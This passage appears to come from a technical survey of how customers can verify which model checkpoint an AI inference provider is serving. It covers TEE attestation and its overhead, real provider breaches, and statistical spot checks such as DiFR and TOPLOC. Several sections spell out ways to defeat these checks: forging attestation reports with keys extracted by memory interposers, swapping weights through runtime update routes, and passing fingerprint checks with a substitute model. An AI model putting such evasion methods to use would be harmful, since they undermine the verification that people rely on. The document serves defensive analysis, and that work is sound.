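*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes moving the check to the GPU, where the model runs. Hashing a 100 GB model on a CPU can take several minutes, and an attacker might alter the weights between that check and their use on the GPU. A GPU could hash them within seconds because it has much faster memory. It could also repeat the check while the model is in service, and one of the paper's example commands does so every 30 seconds. Repeated checks could catch changes that CORDE and Modelwrap would miss, although a provider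 could still swap the weights after one check and restore them before the next.

The design isn't ready to serve as evidence for an outsider. In the Python example, the GPU hashes the model file, and the program then reads the file from disk again to load the model. A host could swap the file between the two reads. Spoczynski and Melara also list hardware attestation as a future feature that depends on TDX Connect, Intel's technology for bringing accelerators into a confidential virtual machine. Without that attestation, an operator could hash a genuine copy of the model and serve different weights.

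Serving programs often rearrange weights in GPU memory and split them across several GPUs. A hash of the weights in memory then differs from the hash of the original file, so a verifier would need a reference hash for each arrangement.

### Linking the report to the final commitment

With Modelwrap, the measurement covers a root hash R, while the training lineage ends at the commitment C. A provider could write C into the measured startup settings next to R, but this would only show that the provider claims R and C represent the same weights.

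A better solution is for the measured software to compute C from the weights as it loads them. It can then put C into the part of the report that programs are free to fill, which on TDX holds 64 bytes. The same space has to cover the public key K and the nonce N, so the software stores a hash of all three:

*D = SHA-512(K, C, N)*

The customer takes K from the connection, C from the public log and N from the original request, computes D and compares it with the value stored in the report. If the machine had loaded weights with a different commitment, the software would have stored a different value. The customer still has to recognise the software's measurement, because other software could store any value there.

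Computing C for a large model can take many hours, so linking R and C once per release with an attested program is more practical. The serving machine then only has to show R, and the customer looks up the matching C.

### When the weights or the code are secret

If the weights are public, a customer can download them, run Modelwrap and compare the root hash with the one in the attested settings. If the weights are secret, the root hash only shows whether the endpoint is using the same files as last month, which is still useful to a customer worried about silent updates. If R also leads to C, the customer learns how the developer trained the model without seeing the weights.

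Secret code is a bigger problem, because the customer can't tell what software the measurement identifies. An unchanged measurement means that the same software started each time, but that software could contain two models and send most requests to the cheaper one. A root hash in the settings doesn't help, because nobody outside the company knows whether the software uses the weights that the hash identifies. An auditor could read the code, build it and confirm that it produces the measurement, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

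Many systems with secret weights aim to protect the developer, not the customer. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the weights stay encrypted until the machine passes attestation and a separate service releases the key. The host can run the model without being able to read it. But NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes the case in which the model provider supplies a malicious virtual machine image, which is the main concern for a customer who suspects the developer of substitution.

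The developer Cohere's *Security Model* lists the company itself among the parties that customers don't have to trust. Outsiders can rebuild Cohere's open code and compare the result with the attested measurement. Some firmware from the hardware and cloud vendors is closed, so customers can't inspect it, though attestation can confirm its version.

### What attestation costs

The most detailed recent measurements are for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares model performance on the same server with confidential mode on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead, but they also report the unfavourable cases. All results in the table are for B200 GPUs with Intel TDX.

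| Model | GPUs | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 | 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | 16 to 64 requests at once | 1.7 to 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, unpatched software | 1 | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34 to 39% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 4 | 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | The same | 2.8 to 3.6% |
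| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | 14.4% |

In confidential mode, the GPU calculates almost as fast as usual, but each command sent to it takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, vLLM sent about 185 commands per generation step. This added 2.28 milliseconds to each step and cut throughput from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Serving programs can avoid most of the delay by bundling commands.

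Qwen3-8B slowed down mainly because the GPU waited after each step while the program copied the new tokens back to the CPU. A patch moves this copying into the background, but in June 2026 it wasn't yet standard in the common serving programs. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds overhead that software can't remove. This overhead mainly affects prompt processing, so the slowdown is greatest for short replies.

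Confidential mode also slows weight transfers to the GPU, from 51.6 to as little as 3.5 GB per second. At the slower rate, filling a B200's 183 GB takes 52 seconds instead of about four. This delay occurs only when the provider loads a model. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation or startup takes.

Results for the older Hopper generation were worse. Schambach and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 and measured throughput losses of 62.8% with one request at a time and 35.0% with 64 at a time. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B on an H100. Some of these losses resemble those on Blackwell with unpatched software, so the newer chips may account for only part of the improvement.

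These figures don't include checking reports and encrypting requests. *OpenPcc* (2026) measured that overhead separately for its open-source attested serving system. For Llama 3 8B on an H100, the system adds a single-digit percentage of the GPU's processing time to each request.

### Hardware without support

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with Hopper, so the A100 and older GPUs don't have it. Confidential computing on Intel's own GPUs was still pending TDX Connect when Spoczynski and Melara wrote in 2025. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how accelerators without native support can be attached to the processor's TEE as an extension. Such an accelerator can't sign its own report, so the customer has to rely on the processor's.

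The largest models are also hard to serve in confidential mode because they don't fit on one server, where eight B200s hold about 1.46 TB. A provider would normally connect several servers through network cards that read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this. The data has to take a slower route through the CPUs, and Asad and Grunseid haven't measured how this affects serving. They expect a new standard for connecting devices to confidential virtual machines to make the slower route unnecessary, once hardware and drivers support it.

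### What large developers have published

Attested serving is already in commercial use, mostly as a privacy feature. According to the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta run such systems in production. Google Cloud also rents virtual machines with attestation for both the processor and the GPU, so smaller companies can build their own.

In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published design principles that treat the confidentiality of user data and of the model as separate goals. To protect the model, its owner must be able to confirm which software receives the weights. A similar check for users is optional and would show that their data goes to the real inference system, not to a malicious program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that without this check, users have to trust the model's owner. Even with it, a user could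 identify the checkpoint only if the measured software also verified the weights against a known digest.

OpenAI has a team working on private inference for ChatGPT and the API. According to the job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing*, the team aims to keep users' data private even from OpenAI, and TEEs are one of the tools. Shiina and colleagues cite a September 2026 white paper on Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's automated review of prompts and responses, which passes on only a limited set of safety signals. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, calls the field an "open area of exploration" and lists software updates among the challenges. Updates also make verification harder, because each one changes the measurement and customers need a new value to compare it with.

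These published aims don't require either company to attest its weights to outsiders. A user who wants to keep a prompt secret needs to know what the code does with it, and the code can protect the prompt just as well when it runs a substitute model. Anthropic's promised prototype, which would trace signed outputs to specific weights, is closer to what a verifier of the final checkpoint needs.

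## How attested serving has failed, and whom it asks the verifier to trust

A verifier who accepts an attestation has to trust several other parties, rather than the provider, about which model is running. Researchers and attackers have found ways to bypass most of these parties' safeguards.

### What the claim rests on

Suppose an endpoint returns a valid report that contains the final commitment C. The claim that the endpoint serves checkpoint C then depends on five things:

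- The chip makers have to protect the root keys that certify their hardware, and their firmware has to work. Anyone with a root key could certify a processor that doesn't exist and sign a report that names C, whatever model was running. A firmware flaw can do similar damage. In February 2025, according to a timeline at Unmitigated Risk, Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check updates to microcode, the instructions built into the chip. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP.
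- People with physical access to the machine have to leave its memory alone. Someone who extracts a signing key can forge a report that looks exactly like a real one.
- The measured program, including all the software it depends on, has to load C and answer only from C. If it doesn't, the report stays genuine while other weights produce the answers.
- Whoever publishes the expected measurements has to list only programs that behave this way. One bad entry is enough for customers to accept a substitute.
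- The customer's software has to check the report correctly. In January 2026, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-4820* (2026) described a critical flaw in dcap-qvl, a library that checks Intel's reports. The library skipped a signature check on the data that identifies Intel's signing program, so an attacker might get it to accept a signing program that didn't come from Intel. Reports from such a program could name any commitment.

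A chip maker could also help a provider cheat. Juraj Bednar, who wrote a program that checks one service's attestations, argues in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) that this is unlikely because small providers have little to offer Intel and discovery would ruin its reputation. The first reason is weaker for the largest AI developers, which are among the chip makers' most important customers.

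### Physical attacks on server memory

Between late September and late October 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard.

| Attack | Memory | TEEs affected | Cost of the device | What the device does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Up to $1,000 | Reads encrypted data |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Redirects memory accesses |
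| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly NVIDIA's GPUs | Under $1,000 | Reads encrypted data |

SGX, Intel's older TEE, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) credits WireTap to Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM to KU Leuven and Birmingham. The WireTap researchers then developed TEE.fail, which extends their work to newer memory. Earlier research had put the cost of this kind of equipment at around $170,000.

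The attacks exploit a trade-off in how server chips encrypt memory. The strongest encryption turns the same data into different ciphertext each time. Early versions of SGX could use it because they protected at most 256 MB, according to a passage quoted in the comments at Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A modern server has to protect thousands of times as much, so its chips use a faster method that produces the same ciphertext when the data repeats. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that someone who records the traffic can therefore match ciphertext to predictable data and build a dictionary.

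TEE.fail only reads memory, but this is enough to forge an attestation. The Intel program that signs a server's reports keeps its key in memory, and the researchers extracted such keys from fully updated machines. An attacker who has a key can sign a report containing any measurement and content. If a customer expects the report to contain a hash of the connection's key, the commitment C and a fresh nonce, the attacker can compute that hash and sign it on a machine that runs a different model.

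The forgery also lets an attacker fake the GPU check without attacking NVIDIA's chip. In a system such as CORDE, customers rely on software inside the virtual machine to check the GPU, and a forged processor report can falsely show that this software ran. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers showed that they could run AI workloads without any TEE protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. The site reported no evidence at the time that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

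After Battering RAM, Intel, AMD and Arm said that physical attacks are outside the scope of what their products protect against, The Hacker News reported. Intel kept that position after TEE.fail, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. The Battering RAM researchers think a real defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption, so servers already in data centres will probably stay vulnerable.

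Since then, the changes have mostly been in how providers use the hardware. After WireTap, Phala, a company that rents out TEEs and serves models in them, dropped SGX and told its developers to prepare for TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing. TEE.fail works against both. In a statement on TEE.fail (2025), Phala told customers they were still protected but conceded that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs.

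Some forgeries don't require anyone to open the server. In August 2025, researchers told AMD how the firmware that starts a machine could misdirect writes inside the processor and forge SEV-SNP reports. The provider normally controls this firmware. AMD acknowledged this as a vulnerability, but it treats the memory attacks as out of scope.

### Why physical access matters more when the provider is the suspect

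The chip makers' position makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. The bank worries mainly about hackers and curious administrators working remotely, and guards, cameras and locked racks protect the servers from physical tampering.

Physical security may not protect a customer who suspects model substitution, because the suspected provider may own the racks and employ the guards. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which is an obstacle for an intruder but not for the machine's owner. According to a news report quoted on Schneier on Security, the attack takes three minutes. Bruce Schneier, the security writer who runs the site, objects that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to withstand.

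The owner also needs to extract a key from only one server, because that key can sign reports for many unprotected machines until Intel revokes its certificate. Intel can't do that if it doesn't know the key has leaked. KU Leuven warns that an attacker with physical access can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

The price of the equipment would not deter a provider willing to cheat, because it is small compared with what substituting a smaller model can save. A provider that rents 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour spends $2,000 an hour. If a smaller model halves that bill, the savings cover the price of the device in the first hour. The provider would still need the expertise and would risk its business if an employee talked.

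Attestation is therefore much better evidence that a remote intruder hasn't tampered with the system than that a dishonest host hasn't. For a developer checking for tampering by its own staff, the strength of the evidence is somewhere in between, because only some employees can reach the servers.

### Phala's server in developer mode

The best-documented failures so far involved software. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported a test of whether AI providers kept prompts private. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes about two million prompts, each containing a unique web address and fake login details for an empty cloud account. If someone tried the login, Dragos could tell which prompt had leaked. At least three providers showed signs of a breach.

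OpenRouter, which routes customers' requests to many providers, removed three of them and withdrew its "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it didn't name the three but linked to an incident report from Phala. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), Miller says Phala was apparently one of them. OpenRouter had been sending Phala about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and the traffic stopped after 11 November.

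According to Miller, the attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE, and the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Miller argues that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that production traffic was passing through software Phala had left in this kind of bypass mode.

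The incident shows that a provider can advertise attested serving and still handle requests on a machine without that protection. For a customer to know which checkpoint answered, their software or an attested gateway has to check the machine behind each connection and refuse to send the request if the check fails. Bednar had found in August that one route through Phala's gateway recorded the result of the check but sent the request even after a failure. It isn't known whether this weakness played any part in the November breach.

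### NEAR AI's exposed control routes

At NEAR AI, another provider of attested serving, the flaw was inside the TEE. The company serves models with SGLang, an open-source program with the same role as vLLM. SGLang has control routes, which are addresses where an administrator can send commands to a running server. One of these routes updates the model's weights, which is useful in reinforcement learning because the training software repeatedly sends new weights to the server.

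Operators are supposed to protect these routes with a password. Miller found that NEAR AI's published settings never included one, which left only the company's proxy between the routes and the internet. The proxy also had a flaw, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker got through it, reached a control route and ran code on the server.

NEAR AI (2026) confirmed in its incident report that the attacker could have observed requests on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. From there the attacker reached other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE. NEAR AI attributes the breach to a flaw in the software inside the TEE. Confidential computing keeps out the operator and the host, but it doesn't protect against such flaws. The report doesn't mention any change to the model's weights.

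NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers and reported it to the SGLang project. But The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) noted that the company hadn't given the flaw's public number or the affected versions. Before the breach, a public security notice, reposted in thenote.app's *VU#281278*, had already listed six critical vulnerabilities in SGLang. The maintainers had released no patches, and attempts to coordinate with them had failed.

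### A valid report from a program that can change its weights

NEAR AI's server could have passed an attestation check before, during and after the attack, because the boot measurement describes the program that started. To conclude that the endpoint serves C, a verifier needs two premises:

1. Program P started with settings S.
2. A machine that starts P with settings S answers only from C for as long as it runs.

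The attestation supports the first premise, but the second is a claim about how the code behaves, so someone has to read the code to establish it. If P has an open route for updating weights, the second premise is false even when P has no bugs. A dishonest provider could start the server with C, let customers check the report and then load a 4-bit copy of C through that route. Modelwrap, Tinfoil's tool for checking every read from the model's disk, wouldn't detect the change if the new weights came from somewhere other than that disk.

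Removing the route helps only if the rest of the program is sound, since an attacker who can run code inside the TEE can probably overwrite the weights anyway. A provider could leave a known flaw unpatched and use it against its own server. If caught, it could say it had been slow to update.

Spoczynski and Melara propose repeatedly hashing the weights in GPU memory, which would make substitution harder. But malicious code in the same virtual machine might replace the hashing program with one that always returns the expected hash.

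Settings that arrive after the measurement can have the same effect. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI service, it found that an insider at Meta could use a startup setting to make the protected machine load extra code, and the attestation would still have been valid. Meta now restricts which settings the machine accepts. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that a TEE must treat anything it loads as hostile unless the measurement covers it.

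Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an attacker used a flaw in the company's management API to add a malicious script to some of the confidential virtual machines it rents to customers. The script may have read decrypted settings, which can contain passwords. On a machine that serves a model, such a script might also be able to change which weights the program loads. Customers could have detected the script only if the measurement covered it and their own software rejected unfamiliar values.

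### What independent reviewers found and missed

Bednar's August audit is the most relevant to which model is running. He examined the encrypted mode of Venice, an AI service that routed requests in this mode through Phala. A customer's program encrypts the prompt to a key from an Intel TDX report. A gateway in a TEE decrypts the prompt and forwards it to an attested router, which passes it to a GPU machine.

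Bednar confirmed the first two steps of this chain but found that the measured claims did not cover the serving software or the model's weights. A customer could therefore complete every check and still have no evidence of which checkpoint produced the response, because the service could have replaced the model without producing an invalid report.

The gateway had problems as well. It ran a development version of dstack, an open-source framework for TEE applications, and built its code at startup from stored files. The measurement didn't identify the finished program, so two gateways with the same measurement could have run different code. Someone could also have added a remote-access key with full privileges without it showing in the attestation report. Bednar still considers the service better than an ordinary promise not to log prompts, which is fair for privacy, but the attestation did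 almost nothing to identify the model.

Another reviewer, teemoon, came close to preventing the NEAR AI breach. The company makes an Android app for the service and has reviewed every software image NEAR AI has published since July 2026, dozens in all. In August it noted that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. Both observations were correct, but teemoon missed that one of the routes could run code and that the proxy could let an outside request through, so it didn't recognise how serious its findings were together.

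Other flaws went unnoticed for longer. The researcher KTibow found that Venice's encrypted mode sent the key for encrypting the answer outside the protected part of the message. Venice's server rewrote this field on every request, so an insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. The insider might also be able to replace an answer and encrypt the new text for the customer, unless the model server signs its responses. Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without finding the problem. Bednar did two of those reviews and Miller did one, as Miller acknowledges.

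Outsiders could conduct these reviews and produce teemoon's warning only because the providers publish their code and attestation evidence. But volunteers have no obligation to look for flaws and may not have the time.

### How defenders have responded

Reproducible builds let anyone confirm that a measurement belongs to the code that reviewers have read, because compiling the same source always gives an identical program. NEAR AI keeps its code, dependencies and deployment settings public for this purpose. However, the software beneath that code may not be reproducible. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that an attempt to reproduce Google Cloud's virtual machine firmware failed because Google builds its own version with proprietary tools.

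Providers can also remove runtime update routes. Most endpoints don't need them, since a provider that releases a new version every few weeks can restart the server instead. The restart produces a new report, and if the measured settings include a hash of the weights, customers can see that the model has changed. Deleting the update code is better than disabling it with a setting or a password, because it leaves reviewers one less setting to verify.

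Public logs preserve the reports and code changes, so an auditor can later check what ran on a particular day. But the logs can't record a change to the weights in memory if it produces no new report.

Professional audits would add time and expertise. Miller knows of only one audit of the software underneath NEAR AI's and Phala's services, zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack, and of no bug bounty programme for these services. Other companies have paid for reviews. In March 2026, for example, Cure53 (2026) tested ExpressVPN's AI service, which also runs in TEEs, and published its findings. But an audit covers only the version that the auditors read. NEAR AI released dozens of images in a few months, so an annual audit would miss most versions, and auditors would have to review the changes in each release.

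None of these measures helps if the provider has extracted a signing key. The main response is to prove where a machine is housed. In the Proof of Cloud scheme, witnesses keep a list of machines they vouch are in a recognised data centre, and a customer accepts reports only from those machines. A key taken from a server in someone's workshop would then be useless. The customer must still trust the witnesses, because the cloud companies provide little evidence to check. For instance, Google Cloud's attestations for TDX and SEV-SNP machines included no real endorsement from Google.

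Proof of Cloud works best when the provider rents its servers from a company that has no interest in which model runs on them. A developer that owns its data centres can appear on its list and still open its own machines. The developer's customers would need outside inspectors in the building, or evidence that doesn't depend on the hardware, such as cryptographic proofs for a sample of responses.

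## Spot checks by a verifier who holds the weights

An auditor with a copy of the final checkpoint can check an endpoint by rerunning a sample of requests and comparing the results with what the endpoint returned. This requires no cryptographic proofs or special hardware. But the results don't always match exactly, even when the endpoint serves the right checkpoint, and for a closed model, the auditor has to hold weights that the developer wants to keep secret.

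### The basic check

The check has four steps:

1. The provider gives the auditor the weights W and the random number r from the commitment. The auditor recomputes the commitment and confirms that it equals C, where the training lineage ends.
2. For each sampled request, the auditor receives the full input (including any hidden instructions), the response, the sampling settings and the seed. The seed is a number from which the provider's software generates all the random numbers it uses to pick tokens.
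3. The auditor runs W on the input and the response and works out which token the sampling rule picks at each position.
4. The auditor compares these tokens with the response.

If the provider serves a quantized version, the auditor can run the published quantization program on W and use the result as the reference.

Checking a response takes less GPU time than generating it, because the auditor already has all the tokens and can process them in a single prefill pass instead of one pass per token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times in practice. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) first gave a figure of up to 100 times, but its conference version says only that checking is significantly faster. The lower figure is probably more realistic for a busy provider, which already makes generation more efficient by processing many requests together.

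At each position, the auditor predicts the next token from the provider's earlier tokens. One mismatch therefore doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

### Why honest reruns differ

Because of rounding, a floating-point sum depends on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware, the software and the batch. Suppose one token's score comes to 5.00 in one order and 5.02 in another, while a second token scores 5.01. The order then determines which token the model picks, and the rest of the response may change too.

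Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, which ran one prompt through a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times. The model always picked the highest-scoring token and still produced 80 different responses. When Lim and Yong repeated GPU runs with the same model and input, four of 20 repeats gave different tokens. They haven't yet found which part of the GPU code is responsible.

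Changing the type of GPU adds more differences. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, searched for the fastest way to run nine typical matrix products on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They found the same method on all three GPUs for only three of the nine products.

Most of this variation isn't random, however. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that unmodified serving software produced identical bits whenever the GPU type, software versions, weight format, division of work among GPUs and batch size were the same. The exceptions were some integer-quantized models, whose code adds partial results in whatever order they finish. For other models, a provider could make its responses reproducible by recording these details. Only the batch size changes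 from step to step, so the provider would record one extra number per step, without slowing down serving.

The auditor may not need the same GPUs as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. It reproduced every intermediate value exactly in the layers Cankaya tested of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Cankaya estimates that checking a daily sample from a large provider this way would take tens to hundreds of processors. The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models.

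### Serving software with repeatable results

A provider can also use software that always adds numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU code that does this for any batch size, and Cankaya estimates that it reduces throughput by about 20%. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang now have modes based on the same idea. DeepSeek built similar code for its V4 models and reports minimal overhead.

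These modes don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) tested them on an H200 GPU. One test is especially relevant to an auditor because it compares the scores from generating a response token by token with those from processing the same text as a prompt. The table shows how many of 384 comparisons matched in every bit. FA3 and Triton are two implementations of attention.

| Software and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
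|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, default | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

A mismatch means that some scores differ, which often won't change the chosen token. But an auditor who expects identical scores can't rely on a mode's name and has to test the mode with the model in question.

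Qin and colleagues wrote their own serving program, Vosti, and used software tools to prove that batching and caching can't change its results, under stated assumptions about the compiler and the GPU. Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than either program's default mode. It runs on only one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, so it can't yet serve most frontier models.

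*LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens with fast, ordinary code, then replays them in a pass of fixed shape and rolls back if the results differ. Only requests that need repeatable results require the extra work. Cooper and colleagues address differences between types of GPU by fixing the order of addition for each matrix size. Their code gave identical results for the main matrix products on the A100, L40S and H100. It runs 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method that does all its arithmetic in 32 bits, but this comparison gives little indication of its speed relative to ordinary serving.

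### Settling disputes between two servers

If honest servers always get identical results, a referee can settle a disagreement without rerunning the whole model. In *Verde* (2025), at least two servers run the same program. If their results differ, the protocol finds the first step where they diverge, then the single operation in that step that caused the difference, such as a matrix product. The referee recomputes only that operation to see which server was wrong.

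Running everything on two servers at least doubles the computation. Verde's total overhead is less than tenfold, even with its library of operations that give identical results on different hardware. The referee needs little computing power, but both servers need the weights, and if the servers collude, no dispute arises.

*EigenAI* (2026) presents a commercial system in which independent parties rerun contested responses. Any difference counts against the provider, so a single rounding difference could make an honest provider look dishonest.

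### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues accept that reruns differ and measure by how much. Their first method, Token-DiFR, needs only the response and the seed. It relies on a common sampling method that adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. For example:

| Token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
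| grey | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

The auditor expects "grey". The gap is zero if the provider returned "grey" and 3.5 − 3.2 = 0.3 if it returned "blue". Rounding can swap two tokens whose totals are nearly equal, so a gap of 0.01 is weak evidence of a different model, but many gaps of 0.3 suggest one. The auditor limits extreme values, averages the gaps over a batch of tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

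The method needs many tokens because a substitute usually produces the same token as the original. In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, 98 to 100% of tokens matched in most honest runs with vLLM, and 93% still matched after quantization to 4 bits. Even with the wrong seed, 85% matched, because the model often gave nearly all the probability to one token.

### Comparing internal activations

Activations, the intermediate results inside a model, reveal a difference between models even when their tokens match. A full set contains thousands of numbers per token, so the provider sends a compressed fingerprint, which the auditor checks by rerunning the model and computing the fingerprint again.

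Activation-DiFR compresses the activations with a random projection, which turns thousands of numbers into, for example, eight weighted sums. The provider and auditor derive the weights for these sums from a shared seed. Activations that are far apart usually remain far apart after compression, so the auditor can measure the distance between the provider's compressed activations and its own.

TOPLOC, from Ong and colleagues, keeps only the 128 largest activations of the last layer, once every 32 tokens. It keeps the largest because rounding errors mostly affect small values, which often arise when two large numbers nearly cancel. TOPLOC stores the positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kB for the full activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The auditor evaluates the polynomial at the positions of its own largest activations and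 checks that the results are close enough to its own values.

Ong and colleagues also describe an earlier system, SVIP, which trains a small extra model to turn the last layer's activations into a fingerprint that depends on the prompt. SVIP also uses a secret that changes regularly, which makes the extra model harder to imitate. However, it needs a trusted party to retrain the extra model, and a provider could learn the secret by signing up as a customer.

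*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi et al., 2026) proposes a scheme meant to let the verifier check inference without rerunning the model or using a GPU. The provider commits to its activations and later opens the parts that the verifier selects. For Llama 2, this adds 0.97% to the provider's inference time. The commitment stops the provider from changing the activations afterwards, but Baser and colleagues note that it doesn't show where the activations came from.

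### What the checks detected

Karvonen and colleagues report their results as an AUC (area under the curve). Here, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a cheating provider scores higher than a randomly chosen batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every cheating batch scores above every honest one.

A test with a high AUC can still produce too many false accusations when an auditor checks thousands of batches. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also calculate the AUC using only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches.

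The experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 prompts and up to 512 output tokens per prompt. The honest runs used one or four A100 or H200 GPUs, and the altered runs used one H200. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three.

| Method | Change to the model or its settings | Tokens per batch | AUC | AUC with under 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
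| Token-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 |
| Token-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Token-DiFR | 8-bit cache | 3,000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| Token-DiFR | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |
| Activation-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
| Activation-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Activation-DiFR | 8-bit cache | 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

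The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, and the temperature controls how random the sampling is. A small change in temperature was the hardest to detect. Token-DiFR was also poor at detecting a simulated bug that made the software pick randomly between the top two tokens 1% of the time. A different average, which gives more weight to rare large gaps, detected the bug with 10,000 tokens. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, both the temperature change and the bug were detectable within a few thousand tokens.

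These results depend on which runs count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face version of Qwen3-30B-A3B out of the main analysis because its scores differed too much from vLLM's. Its average gap was 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights. An auditor who used vLLM as the reference could therefore accuse an honest provider that used Hugging Face's software. The parties have to agree in advance which software an honest provider may use.

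Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on Llama 3.1 8B, the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B, using A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs. TOPLOC detected every substituted model and every altered hidden prompt, with no false alarms. But they chose its thresholds after looking at errors from these experiments, so it may be less accurate on new models. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC fails to detect quantization with its fixed threshold. A classifier trained on TOPLOC's fingerprints does detect it, but Activation-DiFR is equally accurate with 25 to 75% less data.

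### How a provider could pass with a substitute

A matching activation fingerprint shows that someone ran the right model over the text, but a different model may have written it. A provider could generate the response with a small model, process it once with the advertised model and send the matching fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this.

Karvonen and colleagues consider the weakness less serious because the provider would still have to run the model it wanted to avoid. But they estimate that processing finished text is three to five times as efficient as generating it. If processing takes a quarter as much compute as generation, and the small model takes a tenth as much as the advertised one, the provider would use 35% of the compute needed to serve the advertised model honestly. It would save even more if it had to send fingerprints only for the responses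 that the auditor selected later, so every response should come with its fingerprint.

Token-DiFR prevents this trick because the tokens have to fit the seed, which it assumes the provider can't choose. Karvonen and colleagues tested another attack on a simpler check, which measures how probable the response's tokens are, on average, under the reference model. A provider with a 4-bit model can lower the temperature until this average looks normal. Under this attack, the simpler check did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still worked.

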